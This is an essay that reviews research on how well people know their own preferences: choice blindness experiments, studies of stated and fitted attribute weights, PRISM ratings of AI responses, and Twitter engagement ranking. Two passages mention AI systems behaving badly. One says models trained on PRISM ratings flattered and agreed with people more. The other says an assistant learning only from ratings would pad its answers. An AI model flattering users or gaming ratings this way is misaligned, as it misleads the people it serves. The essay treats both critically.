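Across both experiments, Grassi and colleagues estimate that participants covertly detected 65.5% of the swaps they did not report, but the rate differed greatly between photographs and faces. The researchers acknowledge that some of the later identifications may have been deductions. Someone who remembers discussing the left picture, but now sees that they prefer the right one, can work out that the pictures were swapped.

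The design probably also made people more alert than in the original study. They saw eight swaps rather than three, and became more likely to report them as the experiment went on. Only 10 of the 41 people in the first experiment reported the first swap they saw, although 31 identified it later. The swaps were also made on a computer rather than by sleight of hand, so people who saw the wrong picture could easily assume they had pressed the wrong key. When an experimenter hands someone the card they have just pointed to and the picture is wrong, they have to doubt their memory or suspect a trick. Grassi and colleagues accept that people may stay silent for different reasons in the two settings, but see no reason why covert detection should happen only on computers.

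We should therefore treat the 13% in the 2005 study as the share of swaps people reported, since we still don't know how many they noticed. Covert detection also doesn't fully explain the later change in preferences, because people who know they chose one face have no obvious reason to prefer the other a few minutes later. Grassi and colleagues suggest that some people change their minds when the two options are close (one participant called the decision "50:50") and later forget what they first chose.

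### Trusting the experimenter

Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, suspected that people accept a swap partly because they assume experimenters don't make mistakes. To test this, they had a fake Windows error interrupt a computer version of the face task between the first and second swaps. An actor posing as the researcher then came in to fix it. He acted self-assured with some participants and told others he didn't really have the skills for this kind of problem.

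At the next swap, 44% of the people who had met the incompetent researcher clicked "I chose the other card", compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of a control group who saw no error. By the final swap, the differences were no longer statistically significant.

In a second experiment, the actor pretended to be another participant in the waiting room and talked about the laboratory's reputation. Of the participants who heard bad things about it, 25% reported the first swap, while none of those who heard good things did. A third experiment, run online with 442 people, changed only the welcome message and found a smaller difference. In both experiments, the effect had faded by the second swap.

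The actor's behaviour may have changed how closely people checked the picture, or how willing they were to blame the experimenter for a mismatch, but it can't have changed how well they knew their own taste in faces. In the second and third experiments, people with a low opinion of the researchers also clicked the button slightly more often when there had been no swap, which suggests they had become more willing to object in general.

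Marchant and colleagues point out that participants in these studies are unknowingly doing a matching task, because they have to compare the picture in front of them with one they saw a moment ago. Missing a swap can therefore be a failure of memory or attention without any failure of introspection. They also cite a 2013 study by Petitmengin and colleagues, in which detection rose from 33% to 80% when people had an elicitation interview, which guides a person through recalling an experience. Some people who seem not to know what they chose may therefore be able to recall it with better questioning.

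Users may give an assistant the same benefit of the doubt. If it says "you preferred the flat by the station", a user who half remembers preferring another may assume the assistant has kept better records. The assistant would then be wrong to treat the lack of an objection as agreement.

### Choosing between AI responses

In the preprint *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested for choice blindness in a task that AI developers pay people to do. Fifty online workers each read 20 pairs of AI responses and picked the better one in each pair. Four times, the next page showed each worker the response they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it, and asked them to justify the choice. The workers had no label or side-by-side view to help them notice the swap.

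Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants pointed out none. One participant compared two responses about why Lucifer is called the "morning star" and chose the one that linked the name to the planet Venus. After the swap, they praised the other response, which wrongly calls Lucifer itself a planet, as "specific and accurate".

Wu also tried to trace each justification to one of the two responses:

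| What the justification was about | Number of swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It pointed out the swap | 18 | 9% |
| The response the person had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The response on the screen | 42 | 21% |
| Neither in particular, e.g. "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

More people gave reasons that fitted their original choice than reasons that fitted the response in front of them. For example, someone might praise the detail about what Columbus wanted to do, although only their original choice had included it. These people seem to have remembered something about why they chose, even though they didn't object to the swap. They may also have hardly looked at the second page, and so missed the swap while reporting a real reason. Either way, confabulation is a poor description of what they did.

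Language models first sorted the justifications. Wu then checked the sorting by hand and used more models to review the justifications that seemed to be about the response on the screen. Deciding which response a vague sentence refers to takes judgment, and Wu says having people validate a sample would strengthen the result.

Nine participants who hadn't pointed out any swap described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, so they evidently knew more than they had said. Wu argues that this makes no difference to AI training, because developers collect only the choice and can't see what the person noticed. But in this experiment the swap came after the choice, so the first click recorded what the person had picked. The study is therefore better evidence about how people justify choices than about whether their ratings of AI responses reliably record their preferences.

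The low detection rate isn't surprising given the task. The participants hadn't asked the questions, wouldn't use the answers, and had probably never seen either response before. To notice a swap, they had to remember which of two texts they had preferred, for no reward, while moving through 20 pairs. They agreed with the preferences in the dataset only 56% of the time, and guessing would give about 50%. People can reasonably disagree about which response is better, but this suggests that many pairs were hard to decide between.

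A person who asks an assistant for help with a letter to their landlord has more to judge by than the participants in Wu's experiment did. They know what the letter has to achieve, and they have to live with the result. If the assistant replaced the draft they approved with the one they rejected, they would have good reason to check the letter before sending it and might well notice the change. We can't tell from Wu's experiment how often they would.

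### Close calls and long-held goals

Choice blindness is good evidence that people's preferences can be weak when the options are similar, unfamiliar and of little consequence. These preferences aren't random, since people repeated 93% of their ordinary choices between faces. But being told they had chosen the other face often changed what they chose next. In both of Grassi and colleagues' experiments, people were less likely to report a swap when they had been less confident in their choice. With faces, they also reported fewer swaps when the two women were similarly attractive.

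People often seem more likely to notice a swap when they know or care more about the options. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children choosing between familiar chocolate brands caught about 85% of the swaps, and two others in which people were more likely to notice a reversal of an attitude they held strongly. But Marchant and colleagues cite a study in which it made no difference whether the material was relevant to the participants, and Grassi and colleagues found that the chance of winning a prize didn't make people report more swaps.

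These findings give an assistant little reason to trust what people do over what they say. In the 2013 experiment, the trick changed people's later choices as well as their statements. An assistant that saw only the second round would have inferred a preference that the experimenters had helped create. In Wu's study, what people wrote often still contained some sign of their real choice when the screen contradicted it.

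The experiments provide even less evidence about stated goals. The experimenters swapped the face a person had picked, but never tried to convince them that they had been looking for the less attractive one. The swap is like mixing up two similar flats on the flat-hunter's shortlist. They might well accept the wrong one and praise its kitchen. Swapping their goal would mean the assistant falsely telling them that they had said they wanted to live above a bar.

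No experiment here has tried to swap a goal that a person has lived with for years. The moral survey comes closest, because people may have held their views for years before the experimenters reversed their answers, but agreeing with a statement on a survey is different from pursuing a goal. Someone who has wanted a quiet street for years may have slept in earplugs, complained to the council and turned down flats because of it. They can check a false claim about what they want against far more than someone who only glimpsed a face, so they probably wouldn't accept it as easily.

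## Choosing homes and films: how well people know what they weighed

A flat-hunter who says "A quiet street matters most to me" may be describing how they compare flats. If so, researchers can check the claim against many of their choices. Someone who cares about quiet will give up other things for it, such as space or a better kitchen. If researchers observe enough of these trade-offs, they can estimate how much weight the person gave to quiet and compare that with the person's own estimate.

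In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) report five studies with 1,144 people in total. On average, people who had chosen between homes or films reported well how much weight they had given each attribute, and did so better than outsiders who had watched every choice. This counts against step 2 of the argument for discounting stated goals, the claim that people lack introspective access to what drives them.

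### Inferring weights from choices

Psychologists have compared stated and inferred weights since the 1960s, using an approach called policy capturing. Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed the early work in 1971, and the stockbroker studies that Nisbett and Wilson discussed used this approach. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, note that researchers in these older studies often asked each person for more than 100 judgments or choices. The researchers then estimated the person's weights by regression.

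This kind of regression assumes that people score an option on each attribute, multiply each score by a weight, and add up the results. For a home with nine attributes:

value = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Here x₁ might be the home's size, scaled from 0 for the smallest home to 1 for the largest, and w₁ is how much size counts for this person.

But people often take shortcuts. Morris and colleagues allowed for three: deciding on a single attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute that counts, and noting which home is better on each attribute but not by how much. These shortcuts can change a person's choice even when they care about the same things. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and kitchen quality a weight of 0.20, and ignores everything else. Home A scores 0.5 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, while Home B scores 0.3 and 0.9.

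| How the person chooses | Value of A | Value of B | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up the weighted scores | 0.415 | 0.405 | Nearly a toss-up |
| Looks only at size | 0.5 | 0.3 | A |
| Counts size and kitchen equally | 0.7 | 1.2 | B |
| Notes which home is better on each attribute, then applies the weights | 0.75 | 0.20 | A |

People can combine some of these shortcuts, which gives six possible methods, including the full weighted sum. The researchers fitted all six to each person's choices, assuming that people usually pick the home with the higher value but sometimes don't:

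probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

The larger β is, the more consistently the person picks the higher-valued home. The fitting procedure uses the person's choices to estimate β, the weights, and the probability of each method. To check the procedure, the researchers ran it on simulated choosers whose weights and shortcuts they knew. It identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of the simulated choosers and recovered their weights almost perfectly.

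Only 40% of the real participants seemed to use the full weighted sum. The older studies had assumed that everyone did, and Morris and colleagues think this probably distorted their findings about self-insight. For example, someone might always choose the larger home, whether it is larger by 50 square feet or by 1,500. In a weighted sum, 50 square feet counts for almost nothing, so researchers may attribute some of these choices to other features. When the person correctly says that they chose on size, the researchers count this as overstating its importance.

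Economists who use surveys have similarly assumed by default that every attribute people see influences their choices in some way, as Kaye-Blake, Abell and Zellman explain in *Respondents’ ignoring of attribute information in a choice modelling survey*. Their own survey recorded which pieces of information people looked at.

The higher accuracy in the 2025 studies may be partly due to their samples and incentives, as well as to a better model of how people choose. Most of the earlier work used small samples of undergraduates and offered no incentives.

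### What people reported

In the homes studies, participants made 100 choices between two hypothetical homes to rent. A table described each home by nine attributes, including size, kitchen quality and the amount of traffic nearby. Participants had to wait seven seconds before each choice so they couldn't just click through. In the films study, participants chose between real films. The researchers described each film using ratings from a public database for qualities such as plot, dialogue and cinematography. At the end, participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen.

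They then reported how much they had cared about each attribute on a 100-point scale, ticked the ones that had mattered to them, and named the one they had used most. The researchers combined these three answers by the same kind of averaging they had used for the fitted weights. For each person, they then calculated the correlation between the reported and fitted weights. An invented example with five attributes shows how this works:

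| Attribute | Fitted weight | Reported weight | Fitted minus average | Reported minus average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Kitchen | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.01 |
| Daylight | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Commute | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.06 |
| Quiet street | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The average weight is 0.4 in both columns. The squared differences from that average add up to 0.40 for the fitted weights and 0.26 for the reported ones, and the products of the paired differences add up to 0.25. Dividing 0.25 by the square root of 0.40 × 0.26 gives a correlation of 0.78.

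This person reported caring about a quiet street four times as much as their choices suggest, and still had a correlation of 0.78. Someone with a high correlation has the overall pattern about right but can still be badly wrong about the one attribute an assistant asks about.

The correlation also wouldn't change if the person doubled every reported weight, so the researchers measured the average gap between the two sets of weights too. That gap is 0.16 in the invented example. On a scale from −1 to 1, the real gaps averaged 0.13 and 0.12 in the two homes studies and 0.21 in the films study.

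| | Homes, same set of choices for everyone | Homes, new set for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Average without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Average for each person's three heaviest attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| People who reported the fully correct method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

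About half of the people choosing homes used a single attribute, compared with only 15% of those choosing films. These people could score a perfect correlation just by naming that attribute, but leaving them out lowers the averages only slightly, so they don't explain most of the result. The correlations for homes also stay high when only the three attributes people weighted most heavily are counted, which suggests that people choosing homes knew more than which attributes they had ignored.

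For films, that figure falls to 0.42, possibly because films with good plots often have good dialogue too. This makes it hard for viewers to tell which of the two mattered, and hard to separate their effects in the fitted model.

People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. The researchers described each shortcut in everyday language and asked people whether it matched how they had chosen. Between 35% and 47% were right about all three shortcuts, compared with about 17% expected from guessing among the six methods.

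How a person chooses can matter to an assistant as much as the weight they give each factor. A flat-hunter who says "quiet matters most" might reject any noisy flat, or might accept some noise for a much lower rent. People often misreport which they would do, so the assistant would do better to show the flat-hunter a cheap flat on a fairly busy road and ask whether they would consider it.

Decision scientists had expected people to know much less about the weights they used. Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. On average, they predicted a correlation of 0.44. The highest prediction, made by only three of them, was 0.80. Senior faculty were furthest off, with an average prediction of 0.32. But the full group's average prediction for the share of people reporting the correct method, 36%, was almost exactly right.

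### Paid observers who saw every choice

People might have worked out their weights by looking back over their choices, as anyone else could. To test this, the researchers paired each of 421 new participants with someone who had already chosen homes or films. These observers saw all of that person's choices, clicked the same buttons, and then answered the same questions about how the person had chosen. Unlike the original participants, they earned a bonus for accuracy.

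The choosers were still more accurate than the observers. Their average correlation was higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which puts the observers at roughly 0.63 and 0.32. The choosers were also 24 to 35% more likely to report the correct method.

This is a harder test of self-knowledge than the observer comparison in the 1977 paper, where the observers never saw the applicant's file. It also measures accuracy for each individual, so a chooser who knew they cared unusually strongly about traffic gained accuracy, and an observer who assumed that chooser was typical lost it.

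Morris and colleagues think the choosers' advantage plausibly comes from introspection, but accept that they haven't proved it. The choosers might instead have remembered earlier decisions about where to live, or had theories about themselves, such as "I'd hate a small home." If so, we might expect people with more experience of choosing homes or films to be more accurate, but they weren't. Observers of a similar age and background to the chooser, who might share some of the same theories, were no better at explaining the choices either. These checks make the alternatives less likely but don't rule them out, because someone can have an accurate theory about what they like in a home without having rented many.

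An assistant could do better than the observers by fitting the weights with a computer, as the researchers did. The study couldn't show such an assistant to be wrong, because it scored everyone against weights fitted this way. But the researchers' simulations showed that they needed many choices to measure one person's weights accurately, and the flat-hunter has shortlisted only a few flats.

### Fourteen choices instead of a hundred

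Cash and Oppenheimer used far fewer choices. In their first study, 239 people chose from 14 sets of three homes, which differed on six attributes, including commute, mortgage cost and school quality. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and repeated the whole task with new homes one or two days later. Because each person made so few choices, the researchers estimated that person's weights partly from what the other participants preferred.

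Cash and Oppenheimer also measured accuracy differently. For each attribute, they tested whether people who said they gave it more weight than other people did also gave it more weight in their choices. The average correlation was 0.54 in the first session and 0.53 in the second. These figures are not comparable with the 0.80 and 0.86 for homes, which measure how well each person knew the relative importance of the attributes in their own choices. People could partly guess that from knowing what most people want in a home. This knowledge does not help on Cash and Oppenheimer's measure, because if everyone gave the standard answer, their reports would not differ.

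Nobody could have scored close to 1 on this task, so a correlation of about 0.5 is stronger than it may look. In a second study, covering jobs, homes, dating and colleges, the researchers simulated people who followed their stated weights exactly. These simulated people scored only 0.59 to 0.65, compared with 0.48 to 0.51 for the real participants. Much of the apparent lack of self-knowledge therefore seems to come from the difficulty of estimating six weights from 14 choices.

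Cash and Oppenheimer also tested how well each set of weights predicted choices in the other session, where guessing would be right a third of the time:

| | Weights fitted to choices | Weights the person stated |
|---|---|---|
| First session predicting the second | 84% | 82% |
| Second session predicting the first | 83% | 81% |

An assistant that had asked people for their weights would have done almost as well as one that had watched them make 14 choices. But the predictions from stated weights also relied on people's choices, which the researchers used to work out which levels of each attribute people preferred, such as a large or small plot of land. The test was also fairly lenient, because the stated and fitted weights led to different predictions for only about 16% of choices. People can therefore be somewhat wrong about their weights and still lead an assistant to the right home.

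In the third study, about 220 people chose between three pop songs described by tempo, danceability, decade and other attributes, and then listened to all three. The task was hard because the researchers had deliberately used songs that earlier listeners enjoyed about equally. Only 40% of people gave their highest rating to the song they had picked, not much better than guessing, but the weights fitted to people's choices matched 93% of those choices. An assistant can therefore predict very well what someone will pick from a list of features without being able to predict what they will enjoy.

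### What the tables made easy

The homes and films tasks made it easier in several ways for people to know what they had weighed. Morris and colleagues told participants at the start to pay attention to how they made their choices, but did not tell them they would have to report on it. People looking for somewhere to live rarely get this instruction, and someone scrolling through listings on a phone might remember much less about what swayed them.

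The researchers also removed people who misunderstood the questions, admitted to paying little attention, or gave incoherent answers about whether they wanted more or less of an attribute. After all the exclusions, about four in five of the people recruited to make choices remained, but an assistant also has to deal with people like those who were removed.

Making 100 choices in a row may have changed how people chose. Cash and Oppenheimer criticise the older studies for this, arguing that so many choices tire people and push them towards using a single attribute. The same could be true of the newer homes studies, where about half of the participants used only one. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that repeated, low-stakes choices could encourage simple strategies that are easier to report, but argue that repetition could also have the opposite effect by turning the choices into a habit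 that people stop thinking about. The problem is less serious because the participants who used several attributes were still accurate.

The more important limit is that the tables listed everything the researchers later asked about. Nisbett and Wilson's subjects failed to notice influences that nobody would list as a feature of the options, such as the position of a pair of stockings. The 2025 studies randomized the order of the homes and attributes and excluded anyone who picked the same side on more than 80% of choices. This was sensible for measuring weights, but the studies can't be used to learn whether people would have noticed an effect of position. Morris and colleagues suggest testing this directly by using subtle visual cues to change how people choose and checking whether they can report the change.

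The two sets of findings are therefore compatible. People can know that size mattered more to them than the kitchen without knowing that they tend to favour the home they saw last. This is a reason to take the flat-hunter's claim about quiet more seriously than a denial that the order of the listings made any difference.

Many real listings also don't mention noise, and photographs don't show it. If the flat-hunter couldn't tell which flats were noisy, a shortlist full of flats near bars is very weak evidence of how much they value quiet. Before using the shortlist to overrule what the person said, an assistant should check that the listings had enough information for them to act on it.

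### Accurate and inaccurate people look alike

Individual accuracy varied widely in the studies by Morris and colleagues, from almost perfect reports of weights and methods to reports that were worse than chance. The researchers checked whether this was because some methods were easier to report, the model fitted some people's choices badly, or some people had misunderstood the questions. Together, these factors explained at most about a quarter of the variation.

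They then looked for traits that might predict who was accurate. Participants completed tests of attention and reasoning, said how much experience they had of choosing homes or films, and filled in questionnaires about introspection, including one on how much insight they felt they had into themselves. None of these measures reliably predicted accuracy.

Some of the differences may be noise. A correlation based on nine attributes is a rough measure of one person, and the researchers didn't repeat the task to see whether the same people did well again. Cash and Oppenheimer did repeat theirs, and the overall mismatch between a person's stated and fitted weights in the first session correlated at 0.59 with their mismatch in the second. This suggests that some people know their weights better than others, at least from one day to the next, although a single session doesn't identify them precisely.

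An assistant therefore has no easy way to tell which users to believe. Asking them how well they know themselves wouldn't help, because people who felt they had more insight were no more accurate. Trusting only the users who seem clever or experienced wouldn't help either. Since people were usually accurate about how heavily they weighed each factor, the assistant would do worse by discounting everyone's reports than by giving them reasonable credence, at least for choices like these. But it would still misjudge some users badly, and those users might be as confident as the others.

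The assistant could instead check whether what each user says they care about predicts what they choose next. But this takes many choices, and an assistant with enough of them could estimate the weights without asking. Knowing whether the flat-hunter's account is reliable would be most useful in the first two weeks, when the assistant has only a short list of flats to check it against.

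## Rating AI responses: stated priorities against actual ratings

In the homes studies, a table showed people how each home scored on every attribute the researchers later asked about. Someone who wants informative answers from an AI has no such table and has to judge from the text how informative each answer is. Researchers who want to know whether informativeness actually matters to that person have to find their own way to measure it.

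In their working paper *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu reanalysed PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of AI responses, and found that the choice of measure changes the result. According to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), data collection ran from 22 November to 22 December 2023, so the rated models are now almost three years old.

People first used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how important certain qualities in an AI model were to them, such as producing "factual and informative responses". Chen and colleagues call these answers stated priorities and use seven of them. Helpfulness had the highest average, at 90, and reflecting the person's own values had the lowest, at 54. Many people put several sliders near the top, so the main analyses look at which qualities each person rated above their own average. A slider answer can express a goal, but Chen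 and colleagues test it as a claim about how much weight the person gives each quality.

The same people then held about six short conversations each. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered the person's opening message, and the person rated every response on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 responses and 1,396 people. PRISM's researchers had told the models to stay under 50 words, and about one response in eight was cut off mid-sentence by a length limit. Current assistants often write far more than 50 words, so their users may not reward extra length in the same way.

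### Text features and other people's impressions

Chen and colleagues calculated twelve features from the text of each response. They designed seven to represent the seven qualities on the sliders. For "factual and informative", they counted numbers and capitalised words per 100 words, ignoring capitals at the start of sentences. For safety, they counted phrases such as "be careful". The other five, including length and the use of lists, covered things the survey hadn't asked about.

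Length had the strongest association with ratings. Among responses to the same message, those one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, after controlling for which model wrote the response, where it appeared on the screen, and its other features. Relevance to the message came next, at 3.7 points, while cautious phrases made almost no difference.

To test the stated priorities, Chen and colleagues let the weight on each feature vary with how much the person said they cared about the matching quality. In simplified form:

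rating = conversation average + (β + γ × stated priority) × feature + other terms

Here β is the average weight people give the feature, and γ is how much that weight rises when someone places the matching quality one standard deviation higher among their priorities. If people who say they care about informativeness give higher ratings to responses full of numbers and names, γ will be positive for that quality.

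Averaged over the seven qualities, γ was 0.09 rating points, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.25. People's stated priorities therefore predicted almost nothing about which of these text features they rewarded. The clearest sign of a link was that people who rated helpfulness as more important tended to give more weight to relevance.

This result gives less reason to discount what people say than it seems to, because most of the text features were poor measures of the qualities people had in mind. After each conversation, people rated how well their favourite opening response had done on each quality. Containing more numbers and names made hardly any difference to how factual they found a response, although they did find longer responses more factual. They didn't find responses with cautious phrases any safer.

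Chen and colleagues therefore also measured the qualities through other people's impressions. They split the participants in half at random and used one half's impressions, which the other half never saw, to score how factual, creative or safe each model's responses seemed. They then tested whether people in the other half who cared more about a quality gave higher ratings to the models that scored better on it.

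In a joint model, the average γ was 0.85 for this measure and 0.00 for the text features. A third measure, which combined all twelve features according to how well they predicted people's impressions, gave 0.33. People who said they valued safety, for example, tended to prefer the models that others had found safe. When Chen and colleagues deliberately matched each priority with the wrong quality, the link disappeared.

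Averaging may explain part of the difference, because many people's overall impression of a model is less noisy than a word count from one short response. The impressions also covered only the responses people had liked best, and models that did well on one quality mostly did well on all of them. When Chen and colleagues removed this general quality, γ fell to 0.29 but stayed clearly above zero.

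The researchers had planned the test that gave 0.09 and the test of features missing from the survey. However, they had already looked at the link between length and ratings before writing the plan, and they did not register the plan publicly. They planned the analysis of other people's impressions only as a secondary check, and the comparison between the three measures is exploratory.

### How "I want informative answers" can be true

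Suppose the flat-hunter asks an assistant how to find out whether a street is noisy before signing a lease, and gets three answers:

| Answer | Words | Numbers and names | Numbers and names per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: short | 40 | 4 | 10 |
| B: longer, with extra facts | 80 | 6 | 7.5 |
| C: answer A with padding | 80 | 4 | 5 |

The flat-hunter says they want informative answers and rates B above A, which is consistent because B tells them more. But A has more numbers and names per 100 words, so by the text measure the flat-hunter has gone against their stated priority.

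They might also rate C above A because the extra length makes it look more thorough. The flat-hunter would then be influenced by length without noticing, and wrong about how informative C is, but still right that they want informative answers. An assistant that learned only from the ratings would start padding its answers. Taking the stated goal seriously as well would give it a reason not to.

We can't tell from PRISM how often people were in each situation, because nobody independently checked how much information the responses contained. Chen and colleagues' results are also associations, since they didn't lengthen responses to test the effect on ratings.

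People's stated reasons fit this example quite well. How much they said each quality had mattered in choosing their favourite response closely followed how well they thought the response had done on that quality, but barely followed the text features, including length. So "I chose it because it was informative" mostly meant that the response had seemed informative, which may be true even if the person doesn't know why it seemed so. Chen and colleagues had planned this analysis, but people gave their reasons and their impressions at the same time, after the conversation, so some may have adjusted one to fit the other. In Wu's choice blindness experiment, people sometimes praised a response they had rejected.

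### Asking for shorter answers

PRISM's participants also wrote comments after each conversation. Chen and colleagues wrote rules to find requests for shorter or longer answers in these comments. By this count, 7% of people asked for shorter answers at least once, and 24% asked for longer ones.

These requests were a better guide to how much people rewarded length than the sliders were. People who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations rewarded length less, and people who had asked for longer ones rewarded it more. The pattern held when Chen and colleagues used only requests from earlier conversations, so people weren't just describing the ratings they had already given. When the statistical model included these requests, knowing which of the seven qualities a person ranked highest added no detectable information about how much they rewarded length.

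This analysis was exploratory, and its rules for identifying requests were crude. Compared with an independent coder, the rules missed about four in five requests, and roughly a quarter of the ones they flagged were mistakes. People also made the requests after seeing several responses but set the sliders before seeing any, so experience may have helped as much as the more specific wording.

A request for shorter answers is still a stated preference, so the finding is a reason for an assistant to ask more specific questions rather than to stop asking and watch. An assistant choosing which flats to show would learn more from "nothing on the same block as a bar" than from "quiet".

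### What six conversations reveal about one person

An assistant could try to learn each person's weights from their ratings instead of asking. People differed consistently in how much they rewarded length, so there were individual differences to learn. On a scale that adjusts for how widely each person spreads their ratings, the average weight was 0.23, with a standard deviation between people of 0.17. A person one standard deviation below the average would have a weight of 0.06, and a person one above it would have a weight of 0.40.

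Six conversations per person were too few to estimate an individual's weights reliably. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights from half of their conversations and then from the other half, the two sets of estimates correlated at an average of only 0.02. A correlation this low is compatible with real differences in taste. In simulations where people differed as much as the participants seemed to, the correlation for length was only 0.04. The weights also depended on the conversation. For example, people rewarded length more when discussing a controversial topic.

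Chen and colleagues then tried to predict which of two responses a person would rate higher in a conversation the model hadn't seen. A pooled model, which treats everyone alike, was right 65.8% of the time. They added different kinds of personal information to it, and separately tried a better pooled model:

| Change to the pooled model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
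| Add the person's comments from other conversations | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Add which models the person had rated highly | +0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| Add which text features the person had rewarded | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
| Add slider answers, matched to text features | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Add slider answers, matched to others' impressions | +0.02 | −0.11 to 0.17 |
| Use a better pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

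Over 1,000 pairs of responses, the most useful personal information would add about one correct prediction, and the better pooled model would add about eleven. The sliders and the record of what each person had rewarded were both poor predictors of which response a person would prefer, though the record did help to predict how high their ratings would be.

Chen and colleagues expected information from a person's other conversations to predict better than the person's stated priorities. In six direct comparisons, past ratings predicted clearly better than sliders only once, mainly because the sliders had made the predictions worse. The researchers had planned a comparison of this kind but added most of the procedure behind the table later, so those figures are exploratory. The comparison as originally planned also found no clear benefit from either source.

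The flat-hunter's assistant may likewise have learned a lot from other users about which flats people like, so a few shortlisted flats would add little.

### The same people two years later

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested personalised models on people rather than predicting their choices. In September 2025 the researchers brought back 530 of the PRISM participants, who each talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was a small, freely available model. The second was the same model trained on everyone's PRISM ratings, and the third was also trained to adapt to each person's own ratings. The fourth received a written description of the person.

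When people picked the best opening response, they chose the personalised version 31.8% of the time, the version trained on everyone's ratings 28.5%, the original model 22.0%, and the one with the written description 17.7%. After longer conversations, people rated the personalised version 5.8 points higher than the original on a 100-point scale, and the version trained on everyone's ratings 4.3 points higher. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning what people in general like, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' result.

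The poor results of the models given written descriptions of people are weak evidence about stated goals. Some descriptions contained only facts such as age, gender and employment, while others also summarised the person's past ratings and what they had written about how an AI should behave. The models given these descriptions also wrote the shortest answers, and each extra 100 characters raised the odds of being chosen by 57%. Once Kirk and colleagues adjusted for answer length, people were no longer significantly less likely to choose these models than the original model.

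The researchers also showed people their own 2023 statements about how an AI should behave. Although the share of the group using AI models daily had risen from 5% to 32%, 92% agreed that their old statement still reflected their preferences. Nearly half edited it when invited to, mostly in small ways. This suggests that the goals were fairly stable, but people may readily agree with a general statement if they are told it is their own. A stricter test would have shown some of them someone else's statement.

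People's behaviour during the conversations was a poor guide to which model they said was best. Kirk and colleagues recorded which model each person wrote to first and how much they wrote to each. The favourites inferred from these measures matched people's explicit judgments only about 30 to 39% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance. People's ratings and the amounts they said they would pay for each model agreed 72% of the time.

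The ratings are also a flawed standard of correctness. The two versions trained on PRISM ratings flattered and agreed with people more, as scored by another AI model. People rated such responses higher, even after the researchers controlled for length. Someone can enjoy a flattering answer without wanting an assistant that flatters them, and the rating alone doesn't show whether they want one.

### Readers choosing between passages

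In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) had 60 readers fill in a questionnaire about their reading habits and tastes, then make 100 choices, each between two short passages. The researchers concluded that the questionnaires were of limited use for predicting these choices. Their best personal model, trained on 90 of a reader's choices, correctly predicted 75.8% of the remaining ones. A language model given only the reader's questionnaire answers and demographics predicted 61.4%.

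The gap may be much smaller than this. Chung and colleagues tested the personal model after each of ten rounds of training and reported the round that did best on the test choices. Each test had only ten choices, so if they picked the best round separately for each test, luck could raise the score considerably. The best of ten independent sets of random guesses would average about 74%. Successive training rounds are not independent, so the real boost was probably smaller, but 75.8% is still too high an estimate of how well the model would do on new choices.

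Two other results from the same study don't have this problem. A simpler personal model, also trained on 90 choices, got about 62%. The language model that got 61.4% from the questionnaire got the same score from a profile of the reader based on 90 choices. With these methods, asking readers about their tastes was about as useful as watching them choose 90 times.

The questionnaire also asked readers to rate how much they cared about a gripping plot and rich characters, which the passages could hardly show because each was only about 150 words, usually cut at random from a longer work. Someone who wants a gripping plot in a novel might choose the passage with the better description because neither passage has room for a plot. An assistant that took this choice as evidence against what the reader had said would recommend the wrong novels.

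## Social media feeds: clicks compared with what users say they want

Social media companies infer what people want from their choices on a far larger scale. They rank posts by predicting what each user will engage with, and treat engagement with a post as a sign that the user wants more posts like it. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether someone would reply to a post or spend at least two minutes on it. If behaviour is better evidence than words, as step 5 of the argument claims, ranking by predicted engagement should be a good way to find posts people want to see.

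*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts Twitter's algorithm chose with what 806 American users said they wanted to see. In February 2023, the researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown each person. They also collected the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the posts in random order and said of each one whether they wanted to see posts like it when they used Twitter.

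Milli and colleagues found that Twitter users wanted the algorithm's picks only slightly more than the newest posts, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political posts, users wanted the algorithm's picks less than the newest ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform when the algorithm ranked their feed.

The newest posts already reflect what people want to some extent, because users choose which accounts to follow. Predicting engagement added very little to those choices, at least according to users themselves. But the algorithm can also influence whom people follow in the long run, by showing them some accounts more than others.

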